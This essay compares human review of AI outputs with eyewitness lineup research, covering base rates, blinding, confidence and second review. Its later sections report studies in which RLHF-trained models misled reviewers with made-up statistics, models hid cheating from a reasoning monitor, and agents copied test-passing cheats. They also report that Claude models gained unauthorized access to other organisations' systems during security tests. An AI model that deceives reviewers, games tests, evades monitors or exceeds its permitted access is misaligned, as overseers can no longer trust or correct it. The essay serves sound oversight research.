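A team should first find out whether its reviewers miss flaws because they don't look or because they have doubts but approve the work anyway. The online shop could record which files a reviewer opens before approving a change. If the reviewer never opened the file with the flaw, the shop needs to change the workload by screening changes first, or change the incentives by paying reviewers for catching planted flaws. If the reviewer opened the file, doubted it and still approved the change, the shop can adjust the feedback, or collect probabilities and set the threshold itself. Changing the threshold won't help if the reviewer read the file and saw nothing suspicious.

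Planting flaws can serve both purposes, but its benefits are uncertain. Becker and colleagues found that planting targets helped people find the planted kind but not the other kind. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. A team that can afford a second reviewer should therefore compare the two approaches before investing in planted flaws. The team should also keep some known items at the real base rate, as Epping and colleagues advise, because reviewers' results on balanced feedback won't show how they perform when flaws are rare.

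Of these remedies, only screening reduces the amount of work, and it should also weaken the prevalence effect by making flaws more common among the outputs that people see. Its drawback is harder to measure, because the flaws it misses are in outputs that nobody reads. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the screen passed 9,600, of which 20, or about one in 500, were flawed. To be 95% sure that the rate was no higher than one in 500, the team would have to check about 1,500 of these outputs at random and find no flaws.

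## Instructions, blinding and recorded confidence

*Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification*, a 2020 report by Wells, Kovera and colleagues for the American Psychology-Law Society, makes nine recommendations, four of which have clear counterparts in AI review. Police should tell the witness that the culprit may not be present, and the officer running the lineup should not know who the suspect is. Police should also record the witness's confidence immediately and test the witness's memory of a suspect only once.

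### What to tell witnesses and reviewers

In 1981 Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged a crime and then showed witnesses a lineup. They led some witnesses to believe that the culprit was in it and gave them a form with no option for choosing nobody. They told other witnesses that the culprit might not be there and gave them a form with that option. When the culprit was absent, 78% of the first group picked somebody, compared with 33% of the second. When he was present, 87% of the second group still identified him. Because the forms also differed, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect was due to the warning alone.

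Steblay's 1997 review concluded that warning witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup reduces mistaken identifications without reducing correct ones. *A Re-examination of the Effects of Biased Lineup Instructions in Eyewitness Identification* reanalyzed the same studies and found that witnesses identify the culprit more often without the warning. This is what we would expect if the warning makes witnesses demand a closer match, since a stricter criterion should reduce both kinds of identification. Clark and colleagues (2015) argue that most lineup reforms have this drawback, because procedures that reduce false identifications usually reduce correct ones too. The warning is still worth giving, since a witness who assumes that the culprit is present has little reason to reject the lineup.

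Other remarks can have the opposite effect. The National Academies give the example of an officer who tells a carjacking victim that police caught someone in the stolen car, then shows the victim a lineup. A manager at the online shop might tell the programmer that a change "only needs a sign-off", or ask the programmer to "find the bug". The manager would be more neutral in saying that the change may contain no flaws, one or several.

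Teams often give reviewers a general warning that AI makes mistakes. New Jersey's courts similarly tell jurors what can make an eyewitness identification unreliable. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* found that this instruction makes people doubt eyewitnesses more without making them better at telling strong identifications from weak ones. In signal detection terms, it changes the criterion but not discriminability. A general warning about AI might likewise lead reviewers to flag more of both sound and flawed work.

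Labelling text as AI-generated may not make readers more sceptical. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* that most participants believed the labels, but messages labelled as AI-generated were just as persuasive as those labelled as written by a human expert. The messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Finding a policy argument persuasive is different from missing an error, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

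Instructions that tell reviewers what to look for seem more promising. In the experiment by Fox and colleagues, an AI judge detected omissions in medical notes much better when it had to list the facts in the transcript and check the notes for each one.

### Keeping the expected answer from the reviewer

An officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect can steer a witness unintentionally. In a 2017 review excerpted in Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, Margaret Bull Kovera and Andrew Evelo describe how the officer might tell a witness who lingers on the suspect to take her time, but remind one who lingers on a filler to look at all the photographs.

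Kovera and Evelo found that witnesses identify both guilty and innocent suspects more often when the officer knows who the suspect is. Most of the extra identifications come from witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler, and *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias* reports that the share who reject the lineup stays the same. When the officer steers these witnesses to the suspect, their choices count as evidence against the suspect instead of showing that the witnesses may be unreliable.

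According to Kovera and Evelo's *Improving Eyewitness-Identification Evidence Through Double-Blind Lineup Administration* (2020), officers who know which lineup member is the suspect are also more likely to treat a tentative remark as an identification if it is about the suspect than if it is about a filler.

A small police force may have nobody available who doesn't know who the suspect is. A simple solution is to keep the officer from seeing the photographs as the witness looks at them. The experiment in *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* did this with a cover over the administrator's screen that left only the number of the current photograph visible.

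In AI review, the expected answer can come from a manager, a colleague's verdict or the AI's own account of its work. The online shop can withhold all such hints until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Someone who doesn't know where the planted flaws are should then decide which of the reviewer's remarks count as flags. If a reviewer writes "not sure about this time limit" on a change with a planted flaw in the time limit, a scorer who knows about the flaw might count the remark as a catch but ignore the same remark on a sound change. That would make the reviewer's d′ look better than it is.

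### Teachers and a grade from an AI

Knowing that an AI produced a piece of work can also influence a reviewer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a grade of 5 out of 10, telling some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. Each teacher saw a student's work with a list marking its five answers as right or wrong. For some teachers four answers were right, so a fair grade was 8, and for the rest only one was right, so a fair grade was 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

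| Suggested grade | Gap, human label | Gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The AI label therefore increased the gap by 22% when the grade was too harsh, after adjustment for differences between teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The label had no clear effect when the grade was too lenient, but that estimate is very imprecise.

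Under both labels, the suggested grade was always three points wrong, and teachers' own grades were between 1.4 and 1.9 points off on average, even though the list in front of them showed the right answer. The suggested grade may have influenced them much more than its label did. But every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't separate its influence from other reasons for departing from the list, such as sympathy for a weak student.

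Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. Their evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grades, and they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when the AI's grade was harsh.

The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026) that distrusting AI had not made teachers more vigilant (*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she argues that reviewers need training in how their judgment goes wrong, because it is "not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". Her claim about warnings is a reasonable inference,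 but the experiment didn't test one.

Expertise may not protect doctors from an AI's errors. DHInsights describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment. The doctors did not notice this, and they spotted the AI's errors no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

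The online shop could hide whether an AI or a person wrote each change, as METR did in its study of code review. This would keep the label from influencing reviewers, but it would remove useful information if AI systems and people tend to make different mistakes.

### Judging before seeing the AI's view

In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed "sequential unmasking" for forensic DNA analysis, in which the analyst interprets the crime scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's DNA profile. An analyst who saw the profile first might interpret an ambiguous mark in the sample as a match because the suspect's profile has one there. A later version by Itiel Dror and colleagues lets analysts revise their first interpretation within limits, as long as they record the change.

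The programmer at the online shop could work in the same order:

1. Read the customers' complaint and write down what a correct fix must do, including which orders it must leave alone.
2. Read the agent's change and record a verdict and a level of confidence.
3. Read the agent's explanation and any verdict from an AI reviewer, then record a second verdict and the reason for any change.

The first step is the most likely to expose the flaw that affects the customer with two nieces, because the programmer has to think about genuine repeat orders before seeing a solution that ignores them. The third step lets the shop measure the AI's influence. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich used a similar design in *AI adoption by human experts* (2026). They had 372 Danish doctors judge cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a result from either an AI or a standard dipstick test.

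Comparing reviewers' verdicts before and after they see the AI's advice also shows whether the advice helps. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who judged first kept the same initial accuracy as the AI got worse, but their final answers became less accurate. The final answers alone would not have shown that participants did better without the AI.

A reviewer who judges first still has to combine their own opinion with the AI's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the scan.

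Suppose a radiologist and an AI both start from even odds of pneumonia, and each raises them to 3 to 1 after seeing the scan. The combined odds are 9 to 1, or 90%, if their evidence is independent, but should stay at about 3 to 1, or 75%, if both are reacting to the same shadow. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid mistakes in combining the AI's opinion with their own, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI alone than to a person with AI help. A team that has recorded both opinions separately could also combine them with a formula fitted to cases with known answers.

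### Why the first answer counts

If the police show a witness the same suspect again after a lineup, the suspect will look more familiar even if he is innocent, and the witness may mistake a memory of the lineup for a memory of the crime. The Association for Psychological Science's *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* explains that this happens even when police run both lineups perfectly. Experiments described in *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* support this. In one, people who had seen an innocent suspect in one lineup were more likely to identify him wrongly from a later one.

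Praise has a similar effect. The National Academies report that even a remark like "Nice work!" can change how sure a witness feels. In Uriah Courtney's case, the victim first told police that his photograph was the "most similar" but that she was "not sure", and put her confidence at 60%. At trial, she said she would never forget what he looked like.

Brandon Garrett examined 161 wrongful convictions in which witnesses had confidently identified the wrong person at trial. In 34 of them, the witness recalled being unsure at first, and in 64 the witness had first picked someone else or nobody. Courts had lost or ignored an early warning in these cases. The cases can't show how often a hesitant first identification is wrong, because Garrett studied only mistaken identifications.

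In the National Policing Institute's 2020 survey of American police agencies, 84% of those that used photo lineups recorded witnesses' confidence. More than half of all responding agencies did not know of the recent evidence that initial confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

The rule against repeated tests applies differently in AI review because the evidence stays on the screen and doesn't fade or alter as a memory does. A programmer can reread a code change as often as necessary, but their second verdict isn't independent of their first, so the shop should not count it as a separate confirmation. A second opinion should come from someone who hasn't seen the first. The shop should also save the original verdict and confidence where nobody can overwrite them after a customer complains.

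### How often confident witnesses are right

Wixted and Mickes measure accuracy as the share of identified suspects who are guilty, assuming that half of all suspects in lineups are guilty. By this measure, about 97% of high-confidence identifications in Ayala's experiment were correct, and Wixted and Mickes's model gives about the same figure for Houston. Participants in Ayala's experiment identified about 27% of the culprits and 0.8% of the innocent suspects with at least 90% confidence, so an identification at that level of confidence multiplied the odds of guilt by about 31.

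The 97% figure depends on the base rate. The published counts, with both lineup formats combined, give the following shares of correct identifications at different base rates.

| Witness's confidence | Half of suspects guilty | 35% guilty | 10% guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 97% | 94% | 78% |
| 70–80 | 90% | 83% | 51% |
| 0–60 | 79% | 67% | 30% |

The victim in Courtney's case, who was 60% confident, would belong in the bottom row. Even that row's figures would be too optimistic for her, because Courtney stood out in the lineup and the officer knew he was the suspect.

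Confident witnesses were also less accurate when they had seen the culprit from very far away. In Ayala's experiment, 98% of high-confidence identifications were correct at distances of 10 and 60 feet, 96% at 110 and 160 feet, and 89% at 210 feet. Lockamyeir and colleagues found a much larger drop in a 2020 experiment with 3,762 people. Wixted and Mickes calculate from its published graphs that 97% of confident identifications were correct at 3 metres but only 63% at 20 metres, though the second figure is based on just 19 identifications.

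Distance alone does not explain the difference between the experiments, since 20 metres is only about 66 feet. Lockamyeir's task was harder for other reasons, and d′ at 20 metres was 0.29, close to guessing.

### Whether witnesses allow for a poor view

In 2018 Carolyn Semmler and colleagues proposed that witnesses who had a poor view know it and require a closer match before they feel confident. If so, confident identifications should become rarer as conditions get worse, but they should remain accurate.

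The theory is easiest to calculate for a single suspect. Suppose a witness wants the match to be L times as typical of guilty suspects as of innocent ones. With two bell curves of equal width, the match has to reach

d′/2 + ln(L)/d′

standard deviations above the average innocent face. The table assumes that a witness needs an L of 1 to choose anyone and an L of 30 to be highly confident.

| d′ | Match needed to choose | Match needed for high confidence | Culprits identified with high confidence |
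|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.2% |

As d′ falls, the witness accepts a weaker match when choosing but needs a stronger one to be confident. Ayala's participants followed this pattern. The share who confidently identified a suspect fell from 33% at 10 feet to less than 3% at 210 feet.

People don't follow the theory perfectly. With a d′ of 0.29, an ideal witness would almost never be highly confident, yet some of Lockamyeir's participants were. Wixted and Mickes suggest that a few careless participants could have caused the errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people pick a face at random and claim to be certain. About five of them will pick the suspect, who will be innocent about half the time. These random picks hardly matter if 300 other people have confidently identified the culprit, but if only ten have, accuracy falls to 83%.

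Carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. Lockamyeir and colleagues assigned people to distances at random, so careless participants should have been about equally common at each. Wixted and Mickes again counted one-sixth of the picks from culprit-absent lineups as false alarms. Their figures therefore imply that about 22 people confidently picked someone from such a lineup at 3 metres, and about 42 at 20 metres. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that some people with a poor view really were overconfident. They also mean that the 63% is based on the choices of more than 19 people.

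The dispute also involves evidence from Houston. In 2021 Giacona and colleagues found that 87% of confident picks there were of the suspect when the witness had a good view, compared with 71% when two or more conditions, such as lighting or viewing time, were poor. The rest were of fillers. They concluded that a poor view makes even confident witnesses less accurate.

Wixted and Mickes reply that courts need to know how many of the identified suspects are guilty. If 29 of 100 confident picks in fair lineups are fillers, at most about six of the other 71 should be innocent suspects, so at least 92% of the identified suspects would be guilty. Both conclusions can be true because witnesses make more mistakes after a poor view, but most of those mistakes are picks of fillers.

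Other critics doubt that a court can tell whether police ran a lineup well enough for a witness's confidence to be meaningful. Some witnesses are also worse judges of their own memory than others. The National Academies describe an experiment in which confident identifications were far more likely to be wrong when the witness had scored poorly on a test of face recognition.

### Whether reviewers know when they are out of their depth

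The 97% figure should not be applied to AI review, which usually has no fillers to draw mistaken choices. Showups also have no fillers, and Wixted and Mickes put the accuracy of high-confidence identifications in them at about 80%.

Reviewers may also get less warning than witnesses that they are likely to be wrong. A witness who saw a robber from across a car park knows the view was poor, but a programmer who has never thought about customers placing two identical orders has no such clue and may confidently approve a change that discards them. Reviewers are more likely to recognise their limits when the difficulty is obvious, such as when the code is in a language they hardly know.

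The evidence on confidence in such tasks is mixed. Without fillers, a quarter of the undergraduates' most confident fingerprint matches were wrong. Among the AI overseers, Gemma's confidence was informative but Qwen's was not.

A team therefore has to measure how well its own reviewers' confidence predicts their accuracy. It can group their verdicts on items with known answers by confidence and calculate the share that were right in each group, separately for flags and passes. It should also do this for each kind of flaw, because a reviewer's confidence may be a good guide to accuracy on calculation errors but not on omissions. If flaws are more common in the test than in real work, the team should adjust the results to account for that.

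### Sending doubtful work to a second reviewer

If confidence turns out to be informative, a team can use it to decide which outputs need a second review. Suppose Ana, with her d′ of 1.5, checks 1,000 changes, of which 100 are flawed. She passes any change that looks less than 0.5 standard deviations worse than the average sound change, flags any that looks more than 2 standard deviations worse, and marks the rest as doubtful.

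| Ana's verdict | Flawed changes | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 16 | 622 |
| Doubtful | 53 | 257 |
| Flag | 31 | 21 |

A second reviewer as good as Ana then checks the 310 doubtful changes without seeing her notes, and flags any that look more than 1 standard deviation worse than the average sound change. The next table compares this with two alternatives, using thresholds that give all three the same number of false alarms.

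| Procedure | Reviews needed | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 1,000 | 50 | 61 |
| Second review of doubtful changes | 1,310 | 68 | 61 |
| Two reviews of every change, with ratings averaged | 2,000 | 74 | 61 |

Having a second reviewer check only the doubtful changes provides three-quarters of the benefit of reviewing everything twice, for less than a third of the extra work. The gain will be smaller if the two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

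The 16 flawed changes that Ana passed still get no second look, and they are likely to include the flaws she didn't know to look for. The shop could put its random sample of passed changes in the second reviewer's queue, which would also keep the reviewer from assuming that Ana had doubts about every change there.

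## Deceptive work and the limits of the lineup comparison

Unlike a witness, the programmer at the online shop can gather more evidence by running tests or asking the agent how it treats repeat orders. This makes the choice of threshold less important than it is in a lineup. Suppose the programmer thinks a change has a 5% chance of being flawed, and runs a test that 90% of flawed changes and 5% of sound ones fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flaw rises to 49% if the change fails the test and drops to 0.6% if it passes.

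The difference also makes the lineup evidence on format less applicable to AI review. Sequential lineups may do worse partly because each new face interferes with the witness's memory of the culprit, but a written standard stays the same however many outputs the reviewer reads.

### Evidence that nobody uses

Reviewers benefit from extra evidence only if they look at it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on the evidence, though doing so might have saved the run.

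In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later, so a reviewer who reads only the end of the record will often see the result of a mistake but not the mistake.

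The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover. An AI model did the annotation, with high confidence in only 38 of its records.

People may do better if they have to check the work at fixed points. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out whole social-science studies. The agents worked without supervision in half of the 200 runs in the main experiment, and 72% of these runs had a critical failure. In the other half, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Of those runs, 16% had a critical failure.

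The experiment introduced the fixed code and the human checks together, though a smaller test with 80 runs suggests that each helped. The person could also refuse approval, so part of the gain may come from stopping bad studies rather than improving them. Even with the checks, experts found the method for establishing cause and effect credible in only 65% of runs.

### Batches with many flaws or none

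A lineup contains one suspect, so a witness never has to find two culprits. Researchers rely on this when they estimate false alarms or the number of innocent suspects from witnesses' picks. Any number of AI outputs in a batch may be flawed, so neither calculation works for them, and a team needs a separate verdict on every output.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a batch of transcripts with almost nothing to find. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found only in August, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the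 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

With four incidents in 9.2 million transcripts, even a very low false-alarm rate matters. If Claude had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, it would have raised about 920 false alarms.

The four known incidents were also a small test of the search, much like planted flaws. The search found all four, which is consistent with any true catch rate above about 51%, by the Wilson formula. Even that range is too optimistic, because all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner and Anthropic already knew about them when it widened the search. The search makes a large number of similar incidents unlikely, but it provides much less evidence about incidents of a different kind.

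### Outputs trained on reviewers' approval

Unlike a suspect's face, an AI model's outputs can be shaped by what people tend to approve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the main model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. If people tend to approve a certain kind of mistake, the main model may learn to make it.

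Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training when nobody intends it. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then checked outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who checked answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who checked programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

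| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, votes from the Arena website | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 points |

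(Simple tests stood in for human approval of programs, because students in a pilot study had relied on tests like these.)

The miss rate therefore rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time. The models' accuracy barely improved.

More misses could mean that the training made all outputs look better, right and wrong alike. The last two columns make it possible to check. If the share of right outputs stayed the same, then

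extra wrong outputs approved = (rise in approval + rise in wrong verdicts) / 2

extra right outputs approved = (rise in approval − rise in wrong verdicts) / 2

Out of every 100 outputs, people approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong ones after the training in the three tests. The number of right ones they approved fell by 5, rose by 1 and stayed the same, respectively. The training therefore made wrong outputs more convincing but not right ones, so people became worse at telling them apart (lower discriminability).

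A stricter threshold can remedy that, but it makes reviewers flag much more sound work. Suppose Ana catches 74% of flaws and flags 20% of sound work, and training then makes her AI's outputs look better by 0.6 standard deviations.

| What looks better after training | Flaws caught | Sound work flagged | Sound work flagged if Ana returns to catching 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed and sound work | 52% | 7% | 20% |
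| Only flawed work | 52% | 20% | 40% |

In the first row, Ana can undo the damage by flagging more readily. The second row is closer to what Wen and colleagues found, and there she has to flag twice as much sound work to catch as many flaws as before.

The reviewers missed more errors after the training even though they were trying as hard as before. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after the training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, while wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first. Being able to run tests therefore gives a reviewer less of an advantage over an eyewitness when the AI's training has favoured programs that pass simple tests. In the question task, the trained model supported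 wrong answers with made-up statistics and more consistent arguments.

The results also weaken the case for using confidence to decide what gets a second review. After the training, people approved more wrong answers to questions with complete confidence, and a team that rechecked only doubtful verdicts would have let those through. (The bonus scheme discouraged people from answering "50%", so their stated confidence was not a true probability.)

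These models were small and built on systems from 2023, and the reviewers had limited time. Experts with more time might have done better. The training signal also matters, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

Later research found a similar problem with AI reviewers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which an AI monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. A team that wants to continue using a review procedure to measure its AI should therefore not train the AI on that procedure's verdicts.

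This is difficult in practice, because oversight is partly meant to correct the system. Gaube and colleagues list retraining as one way overseers can intervene. A team could use some reviewers' verdicts for training and reserve others for measurement, preferably those from slower, more thorough checks.

Planted flaws are also a weaker test, because they have not been through training that favours errors people overlook. Wen and colleagues found such a gap with an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from ordinary training. A team should therefore include real errors from its current model among its test items and replace them when the model changes.

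However, the catch rate can fall even when reviewers miss fewer mistakes. Suppose a model makes 20 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones in every 100 outputs, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 30% of the subtle ones. They catch 70% overall and miss nine. If a better model makes only five obvious mistakes and the same 10 subtle ones, the catch rate drops to 50%, but reviewers miss only 7.5 on average. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the models made about as many mistakes as before, so the lower catch rate meant that reviewers missed more of them.

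### Flaws that every draft shares

Side-by-side review can't reveal a flaw that every output has. Suppose the online shop's agent writes four drafts of each fix and each draft has a 30% chance of being flawed. If the drafts go wrong independently, all four are flawed in 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of cases. If the flaws instead come from a single misreading of the complaint that all four drafts share, all four are flawed in 30% of cases.

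Most sets of drafts will fall between these extremes. The next table keeps the chance of a flaw in each draft at 30% and varies how often all four share a misreading.

| Shared misreading | All four flawed | Some flawed, some sound | All four sound | Chance of a flaw if all four are alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8% | 75% | 24% | 3% |
| 10% of sets | 10% | 57% | 33% | 24% |
| 20% of sets | 20% | 33% | 47% | 30% |
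| 30% of sets | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

The last column counts drafts as alike when all are flawed or all are sound. If the drafts' errors are independent, agreement among them cuts the chance of a flaw from 30% to 3%. If the drafts share a misreading in 20% of sets, four matching drafts are as likely to be flawed as a single draft. The reviewer can't tell from the drafts which row applies.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

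Agents can also pick up flaws from each other. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. If four agents wrote drafts after seeing an accepted cheat, and each independently had a 94% chance of cheating, all four drafts would be cheats 78% of the time.

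In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, an almost perfect hit rate. But the cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw them went on to cheat. A reviewer's d′ measures how well the reviewer sorts finished work, but not how rejected work affects the agents who see it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

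The timing of an honest agent's warning about the faulty test also mattered. When the warning came before the record marked the cheat as accepted, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when it came after. Vaid therefore recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

How a team describes its review can also change how much flawed work it receives. When agents couldn't see any teammate's work, adding one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. A team that adds such a sentence has changed the base rate of cheating and should measure it again.

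Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in real work. The results also varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a team can't assume that one company's models will always be safer.

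For side-by-side review, the simplest precaution is to use a separate session for each draft, so that no agent sees another's draft. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Agents in separate sessions can still misread the complaint in the same way, even though they can't copy each other.

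### Drafts from other models and from people

A draft from another source helps if that source makes different mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent misreads 30% of complaints and repeats the misreading in every draft. If a second model repeats half of those misreadings, then even with one of its drafts added, the reviewer will see the same misreading in every draft for 15% of complaints, with no difference to notice. If it repeats only a tenth of them, that falls to 3%. The shop can measure the overlap by giving the second model old complaints that the first misread.

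Using different models would have worked well on Vaid's problems, because a report from Claude Opus 5.5 that the test was faulty would have stood out among a set of cheats. It would not have helped with the omissions that every AI system missed in Litvak's psychology papers. Zhu and colleagues cite several studies in which AI outputs resembled each other more than people's did, which suggests that a person's draft would add more variety than another model's. But those studies concern the variety of ideas, not whether models make the same errors.

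People can share a misreading too, particularly if the complaint is ambiguous. A person's draft also costs much more, and it may look so different from the AI's that the reviewer notices the style before the substance, just as a witness notices the only goatee in a lineup. The programmer avoids both problems by writing down the requirements before seeing any draft, and can use them to find a flaw even when all the drafts are alike.

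### How far current methods can rule out misalignment

The hardest flaw to find by reviewing outputs is one in the model itself. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might still produce good work nearly all the time. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones and tests of their behaviour.

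Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

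Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reviewer with an unknown hit rate presents the same problem. Suppose a method gives a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low should be only 83% sure after a reassuring result.

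The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Some of the difficulty comes from training. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with human approval, and here it affects the evaluation of a whole model.

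Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A suspect looks the same whether or not he knows he is in a lineup, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently, so its results on test items may not predict its behaviour in real work. Checks of real work are only a partial safeguard, because small samples usually miss rare behaviour and checks of any size miss what reviewers can't recognise.
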